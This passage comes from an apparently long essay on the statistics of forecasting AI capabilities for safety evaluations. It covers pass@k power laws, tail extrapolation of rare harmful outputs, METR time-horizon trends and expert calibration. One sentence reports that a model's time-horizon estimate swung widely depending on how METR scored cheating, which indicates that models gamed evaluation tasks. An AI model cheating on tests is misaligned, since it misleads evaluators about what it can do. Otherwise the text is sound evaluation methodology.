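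1 − pass@k = ∫(1 − p)ᵏ c·p^(α−1) dp ≈ c·Γ(α)·k^(−α),

where Γ(α) is the gamma function, a constant once α is fixed. If α is 0.5, halving the share of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts.

The forecast therefore depends on how many tasks have very small success rates, which is hard to estimate from a few attempts per task. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per task do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks. Two sets of tasks can produce identical results at n attempts but different results with more attempts. If all we know is that 90 per cent of tasks remain unsolved after 16 attempts, the share unsolved after 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.14 to 90 per cent.

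The full pattern of successes narrows the range, sometimes a lot. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per task and asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per task could have concluded about results at 1,000. In four cases, the highest share of unsolved tasks compatible with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per task, the range for the two sets of competition mathematics results shrank to about 3 per cent. Extra attempts on each task can therefore narrow the range in a way that adding more tasks cannot.

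A fitted curve hides this uncertainty because it gives only one answer from the range. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the usual fitting method treats its data points as independent although they come from the same samples, and that the final power law may not appear until k is large. Curve fitting helps little with a task that has never been solved. In the public data, 87 of 140 programming-contest tasks had no success in 10,000 attempts, and no curve can show which of them are impossible for the model and which are just very hard.

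### Forecasting from the extreme tail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses a related problem. A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and see no dangerous output, but users will send far more. The paper's method forecasts how dangerous the worst of those later queries will be.

For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. One query in n has a score of at least Q(n), so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Solving for the score gives

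Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

This means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability by the same ratio. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2 per cent, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7 per cent, for the worst in 100,000.

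Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on sets of queries up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings for that measure, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent of forecasts were too low. They suggest the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That is true on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the range they checked.

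The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the last test query and the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. Test data cannot confirm either condition. If one kind of query makes up 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while a million user queries would include about 100. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted output was a reply beginning with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the extrapolation was only eightfold.

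They also separate the sources of error: random noise in the highest scores usually pushes the forecast up, a missing kind of query pushes it down, and a curved tail can do either. To reduce the error, they train the model itself until its tail fits the line, which cut the squared forecast error 14- to 60-fold in their two main experiments. This helps a developer who can retrain the model before release, but not an outside evaluator who can't change the model.

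### Which errors are on the safe side

For a safety claim, an estimate that is too high errs towards caution.

| Method | Usual direction of error | What can reverse or worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n bound from full runs | Cautious | A weak set-up, or runs that share a cause |
| 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with a correct p | Cautious if attempts share a cause | Too low if the agent learns or keeps progress |
| Milestone method | Too low if other routes exist | Too high if prepared starts are cleaner than the agent's own work |
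| Expert best-of-N | Too low | Longer tasks make it worse |
| Power law in repeated attempts | Either | Too few attempts per task |
| Tail extrapolation | Slightly too high in the original tests | Too low if the test set lacks a dangerous kind of query |

The errors in the milestone method do not reliably cancel, so an evaluator can't assume that clean starts will compensate for unexpected routes. If the company wants to publish an upper bound for its unsolved task, its most defensible figure is the 5 per cent from 60 full runs. Stage tests are still worth running because they show where the agent gets stuck. But if the company multiplies the stage success rates and gets a figure far below 5 per cent, it should state which assumption lowered the estimate and test that assumption on tasks the model can sometimes complete.

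## Extending capability trends to longer tasks and later models

Sixty failures limit what one model can plausibly do on one task, but the imaginary company also wants estimates for month-long projects, which are expensive to test, and for the models it will have next year. It could get both by extrapolating a trend in time horizon. METR publishes the best-known trend together with its data, so outside researchers have refitted it and seen which results depend on choices in the analysis.

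### From task results to a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

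A task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The company's month-long project is a 160-hour task only if the later parts depend on the earlier ones.

Each AI attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the AI completes a task of human length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

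The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. The probability of success is therefore 50 per cent when t equals h, which makes h the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer.

Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. At 80 per cent success the odds are 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β = 4, and the 80 per cent horizon is

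t = h(1/4)^(1/β).

With natural logarithms, h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 give an 80 per cent time horizon of about 1.2 hours. These values are roughly METR's March 2026 fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the company's model had the same curve, its odds of success on a 160-hour project would be (12/160)^0.6, or about 0.21, which is a 17 per cent chance. Treating the project as twenty independent days gave 0.3 per cent.

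The 17 per cent would be an average across projects, whose individual chances of success could differ widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured the same effect across 26 AIs. They found that 83 per cent of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if repeated runs were independent. A client whose project is one the model consistently fails would therefore gain little from asking it to try again.

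### How easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones

The curve has only two adjustable numbers for each AI, so results at one end change the estimate at the other. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, January 2026), Thomas Kwa points out that improving on the hard tasks an AI completes 20 per cent of the time can lower its 80 per cent horizon.

In March 2026, METR removed a penalty term that had mistakenly flattened all the curves, which cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Alexander Barry then wrote a research note for METR that checked for other weak points. Most of the checks focus on Opus 4.6, whose horizon estimate was the longest at the time and so depended most on assumptions about the shape of the curve.

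In one check, replacing Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so each failure there greatly worsens the fit. Flattening the whole curve reduces this effect, but also moves the 50 per cent crossing to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

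The company's forecast is even more sensitive. A 50 per cent horizon of 9 hours and a slope of 1 would give an 80 per cent horizon of 2.25 hours, close to Barry's altered fit. The predicted success rate on a 160-hour project would fall from 17 per cent to 5, while the 99 per cent horizon would rise from 20 seconds to more than 5 minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

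Barry also tried about ten other curves. One of them capped success at 99.5 per cent because people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50 per cent horizon and 2 for the 80 per cent horizon.

To compare the curves, Barry removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve without it and scored the predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each AI apparently adds more noise than information. With a shared slope, the 80 per cent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 per cent horizon, so it is not separate evidence about an AI's reliability.

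A handful of tasks can change a time-horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve can. About 15 per cent of the task suite is public, and dropping those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from five machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, which therefore account for several hours of its estimate. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. The scores may well be genuine, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

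### How well the task lengths are known

The formula treats task length t as exact. Barry compared times for tasks that several people had timed, and about 80 per cent of single attempts fell within threefold of the true length. For tasks with both a prior estimate and a measured time, about 80 per cent of estimates fell within fourfold. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor to METR's task collection reports that the dataset listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

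Task-length data are least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the other lengths. The highest values in noisy data also tend to be overestimates, so a listed length of 20 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

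Barry estimated the size of that effect by adding noise to the task lengths, recording how far the horizon moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave a reduction of about 30 per cent for the best models, but the extrapolation is imprecise and anything from 0 to 60 per cent is possible.

METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which creates a bias in the opposite direction because those people would probably have needed longer than the ones who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts and found horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer.

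| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15 per cent |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | Best models fall by about 30 per cent (0 to 60) |
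| Failed human attempts taken into account | Horizons rise by 28 to 47 per cent |

The effects overlap, so an evaluator can't multiply them to get a corrected figure. Most also fall within the published uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any analytical choice. The interval reflects random redraws of tasks from the existing suite, but not kinds of task that METR never included.

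### What one doubling means

METR's headline trend is measured in doublings of the time horizon, h, which can sound like a bigger improvement than the change in success rate on a given task. With a shared slope β, doubling h multiplies the odds of success by 2^β on tasks of every length. If β is 0.6, the odds rise by about half, so an AI that completed a task 50 per cent of the time would complete it about 60 per cent of the time.

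The calculation assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data by replacing log t in the formula with a curve f(log t), shared by all AIs, that can be steeper at some task lengths than at others but never falls. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, estimated from which AIs pass it, and similar tasks can share part of that difficulty.

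The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes only a small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. AIs with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have fairly similar success rates on tasks of every length.

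On held-out task families, both versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat region barely changes the estimate for a current model. It does change the historical trend, because part of the rise in horizons during the GPT-4 era came from the scale rather than from more capable AIs.

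The same thing could happen again with longer tasks. METR has no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the relationship to stay straight beyond that length. If tasks of 40 and 400 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AIs, a modest improvement would extend the model's horizon past the company's month-long project. If difficulty instead rose steeply after 40 hours, perhaps because projects of that length require the model to revise its own early decisions, the horizon could stop growing even as the model kept improving. Checking the fit on today's tasks can't distinguish these cases.

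Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to a length of time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own improved model did. METR's chart therefore appears to be a good record of ability on this suite, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

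### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

A forecast needs a starting level and a rate of growth. METR estimates the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons against their release dates. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor c, each logarithm shifts by log c, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the time horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human completion times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

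The company can convert these errors into shifts in the forecast date. If its model starts at 12 hours, reaching 160 hours takes about 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months at one doubling every 131 days. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting level moves the date by about 5 months, and a 10 per cent error in the doubling time moves it by less than 2. For targets beyond 160 hours, the same percentage error in the doubling time moves the date further, while the effect of the error in the starting level stays at about 5 months.

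ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data. If it did, the recorded times would understate how long an ordinary professional needs, mostly on the hardest tasks, and true horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the rate than any of these adjustments to the human times. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

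| Models included | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Doubling time, new suite (days) | Months from 12 to 160 hours, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 24 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 16 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 11 |

The last column is simple arithmetic from METR's figures. The entry for 2019 onwards on the new suite uses old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. The starting year matters even more than the suite, and the data alone can't show which year is best. A later start better reflects current methods but leaves fewer models to fit.

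All these dates are for 50 per cent success. If the company needs its model to complete 80 per cent of projects, the 50 per cent horizon has to reach about 1,600 hours with a slope of 0.6, or 640 hours with a slope of 1. With a doubling time of 131 days, that adds 14 months in the first case and 9 months in the second.

### Rival growth curves

A constant doubling time is an assumption. The table compares it with two hypothetical alternatives, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less or 10 per cent more time than the one before. All three start at 12 hours with a doubling time of 131 days.

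| Growth | Months to 160 hours | Months to 2,000 hours (about a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10 per cent faster | 14 | 23 |
| Constant doubling time | 16 | 32 |
| Each doubling 10 per cent slower | 18 | 44 |

The predicted dates for the month-long project are similar in each case, but those for the year-long project are almost two years apart. The accelerating curve would also reach every possible task length within about three and a half years, because its doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Few people would accept that prediction literally, but the curve looks quite ordinary over the next year.

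*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows that the real data leave this question open. Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. The curves predicted held-out observations almost equally well and were almost equally well calibrated. They gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are off by an order of magnitude, much more than the twofold range among Barry's fits.

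METR defends the exponential because it fitted models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to describe those six years with an exponential but weaker reasons to extend it, since the early part of an S-shaped curve would also show no slowdown. The comparison also predates the models behind the faster recent trend.

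The curve for growth over time is separate from the logistic curve that relates success to task length. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, one commenter objected that the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Another replied that many different success curves still produce an exponential trend. Both are right, because the objection is about one model's time horizon, while the reply is about the trend across many models.

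METR's suite is running out of tasks that the best models fail, so results from newer models help less than they normally would in choosing between growth curves. The interval that Cotra gives for Opus 4.6 spans about 16 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. At that rate, the time horizon four months later, for GPT-5.6 Sol, would have been a little over 20 hours. METR's estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating, so the same model could be evidence that growth had stalled or sped up sharply. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still judged that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. An evaluator can have some confidence in that judgment without knowing the current doubling time.

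### Estimating difficulty without timing people

Timing people on tasks is slow and expensive, and nearly impractical when a task takes a month. An alternative is to estimate each task's difficulty from which AIs pass it, then use tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. Nguyen and Fithian tried a version of this, estimating task difficulties and AI abilities from passes and failures alone before bringing in human times. This version predicted success nearly as well as their main models.

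An evaluator could then use a task's difficulty to estimate how long it would take a person, even if nobody has timed it. The estimate is least reliable where the curve is flat, since tasks of the same difficulty there could take anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond the longest timed task, the evaluator has to assume the shape of the curve, which a longer benchmark is supposed to reveal. And if every AI fails a task, the evaluator can tell only that it is harder than the rest, not whether it would take a person 100 hours or 1,000.

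Combining benchmarks into one index widens coverage but loses the conversion to hours. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a single benchmark can't track progress for long because it distinguishes models only while they score between 0 and 100 per cent, and models now pass through that range quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks through the models they have in common. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so it can place older models using easy benchmarks and newer models using hard ones.

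The index therefore remains usable beyond the range of METR's tasks, but its points have no meaning outside the scale. A benchmark can rank models correctly even if equal differences in score don't reflect equal differences in ability. If the index rises by the same number of points each year, capability could be growing steadily or exponentially, depending on how much capability a point represents. Using human time partly solves this problem for METR, because an hour of work means something to a client, but the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes shows that the problem remains.

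Forecasters sometimes combine the two measures by plotting log time horizon against the index for models that have both, fitting a line, and reading off a horizon for newer models that have only an index score. This uses more evidence than METR's tasks alone. But the newest models fall outside the range of the data used to fit the line, so any error in the slope distorts their estimated horizons more with each release. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons obtained this way far exceed the figures OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work.

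### Whether agreement between benchmarks is independent evidence

METR repeated its analysis in other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differed widely. Supporters of the time horizon metric cite this as evidence that the trend is not limited to one set of software tasks.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote a January 2026 critique of METR's chart, disputes this in remarks published by Transformer. He argues that annotators guessed many of the human completion times in the other domains, that the tasks were unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of these benchmarks. If the benchmarks share their sources of error, ten similar trends may provide little more evidence than one.

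METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It describes its tasks as cleaner than real work. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In its view, an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's ordinary day of work.

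That answers a claim about level, but Witkin's point about training also affects the rate of improvement. If companies focus more each year on tasks a program can mark, scores on those tasks will rise faster than ability on other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately sought improvement and a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, on which models have no external tools, did not show this acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before newer reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

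Human time can also fail as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between how long people took on video-understanding tasks and how often AIs succeeded at them. A horizon could still be calculated from such data, so the company should plot difficulty against human time for its own 40 tasks before it relies on the trend. It should also not expect a slope fitted to METR's software tasks to hold for tasks such as negotiating with suppliers.

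### How the assumed cause changes the forecast

Trend lines contain no reason for the trend. A forecaster who supplies one can get a very different answer from the same points.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small share of their total computing budget. Once it becomes a sizable share, that spending can grow only about as fast as the total budget, so the post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

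Suppose the company's model again starts at 12 hours. It reaches 160 hours in just over 13 months if growth is tenfold a year, and in about 28 months if growth is threefold. If growth slows from tenfold to threefold after six months, it takes about 22 months. The historical data are the same in all three cases and don't show when growth would slow.

Epoch AI's findings fit this explanation fairly well, since the acceleration appeared mostly where reinforcement learning works best. They don't show when the effect will run out. A forecaster who thinks AI systems are increasingly speeding up AI research would instead expect doubling times to shorten, and could cite the same acceleration as evidence.

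The causes imply different trends, which an evaluator could check before the horizon reaches 160 hours. If reinforcement learning is responsible, growth should slow as the share of computing used for it levels off, and performance should lag on tasks that are hard to grade automatically. If AI research is speeding itself up, progress per unit of computing should rise, including in areas that companies have not targeted. Both checks require training budget figures that companies mostly keep private. Until it has those figures, the company could reasonably use the trend to decide when to test again, with the earliest plausible date as its deadline, and rely on new tests to measure its model's current level.

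## Scoring forecasters and experts on questions that have answers

The company's forecast depends on the judgement of whoever chose the growth curve, and any estimate of the harm a future model might do will depend on judgement even more. Nobody can score those estimates yet, but the company can test the same method or person on related questions whose answers it can check.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) set out two conditions an estimator must meet to be considered reliable. It should be accurate on similar questions with checkable answers, and its estimates should move in the right direction when it receives relevant evidence.

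### Backtesting a forecasting method

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used backtests to compare six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They split 38 language models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's scores.

The simplest methods predict a score directly from a model's release date or the computing used to train it. The others first predict a measure of general ability. One such measure is Elo, a rating based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The Elo method has two steps:

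z = c·x + d, then y = σ(e·z + f),

where x is the release date, z is the Elo rating, y is the benchmark score and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when predicting directly from the date and 9.5 points when going through Elo. A measure built from other benchmark scores did slightly better (8.2 points), but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because almost every leading model had a public rating.

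They then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best public scaffold | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), per cent | 54 | 87 | 88 | 80.9 |
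| Cybench (hacking competition tasks), per cent | 55 | 66 | 62 | 82 |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best-scaffold forecasts, which are the fair ones to compare with record scores, were 6 points too high for SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was also far too low, but it used results that METR had obtained with little elicitation effort, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to reach the human-expert score around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The real date fell inside that interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans almost eight years.

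The backtest gave little indication that the forecasts could miss by as much as they did on Cybench. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts ran for almost a year. It also used question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agent tasks, and most of its models predated the rise of reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

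The survey respondents and the statistical method made almost the same predictions for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, and on each benchmark both missed in the same direction. Their agreement was weak evidence that either was right, probably because both relied on the same past scores.

Backtesting an AI forecaster needs an extra precaution because the model's training data may include the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a system that limits an agent's searches to material published before the forecast date and can generate new questions as newer models' training data come to include the old outcomes. The best agents matched the market consensus when they could search, but every model fell short of it without search.

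### Forecasters' records on AI progress

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey of 421 people. In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year.

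From 12 hours in February, the horizon would only need to double once more to reach 24 hours by December. It would reach about 60 hours at METR's 131-day doubling time, and almost 130 at the faster 89-day rate. But the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours. If that was the true figure, growth at the 131-day rate would bring the horizon to about 26 hours, and the original forecast would look excellent.

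Cotra therefore also considered individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure horizons through the end of the year, so even this forecast of a published number may never get a reliable score.

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

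Todd gives two reasons for the error. Many of the forecasts fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who sees a rise from 2 to 4 and expects another two points next will be badly wrong.

The review's timing probably exaggerates how often people underestimated progress, because by October a forecast for December can already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed that figure by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high, but nobody could score it yet. But this bias can't explain the size of the FrontierMath error.

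Forecasters have also overestimated AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would complete three core tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. If the company had raised every forecast to correct for past underestimates of benchmark results, it would have made this one less accurate.

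Forecasters' stated uncertainty was also less reliable outside benchmarks. In the survey of 421 people, respondents could give ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the correct answer. According to Epoch AI, 87 per cent of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified contained the answer, compared with 58 per cent of those for AI companies' revenue.

### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts in other fields have long needed estimates they couldn't check. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s, uses seed questions to decide how much weight to give each expert. These are questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from food safety: of 11,277 samples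 of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many contained salmonella? The answer was 200.

For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. With N seed questions, the mismatch is

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in range i and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. The information score is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

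Suppose the company puts ten seed questions to three experts. (The information scores are invented, and the cutoff is 0.05.)

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 59% |
| B, more precise | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 41% |
| C, very precise | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

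Expert C's ranges were narrow, and six of the ten true values fell outside them when only about one should have. The company then asks the experts for the chance that attackers using its next model will cause more than $1 billion in damage in a year. A says 10 per cent, B says 20 and C says 60. The simple average is 30 per cent, but weighting the experts by their performance on the ten earlier questions, which were about other things, lowers it to about 14.

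### Whether the weights improve predictions

Performance weights will usually score well on the seed questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore set the weights using 80 per cent of the seed questions in each study and scored the combined forecast on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues later extended the test.

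The weighted forecasts scored better overall than the equally weighted ones because they were more precise, but their average calibration score on the held-out questions was somewhat lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. That may be a good trade-off for a general forecast, but a company setting a safety limit might prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting gives.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and recalculated the scores. Experts differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, and chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in a million. So some people are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of questions.

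Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, so it makes sense to test experts before relying on them. But these results only compare seed questions with other seed questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely observe the quantities they want to know, which is why they consult experts.

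### A biorisk forecast that is only half checkable

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

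The participants also estimated when a model would match the virologists, and models soon did, much earlier than most of the experts had expected. The estimated fivefold increase in risk can't be tested in a comparable way. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7 per cent under the lower estimate and 98.5 per cent under the higher one, so such a year would barely help to distinguish between them. Even an epidemic wouldn't show that AI had raised the risk, because people could have caused it without AI.

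Getting the date wrong also doesn't show that the experts were wrong about the consequences. They may underestimate how quickly AI will learn to answer virology questions and still understand how much those answers would help an attacker. A machine-learning researcher, on the other hand, might predict the test score perfectly and know nothing about growing viruses.

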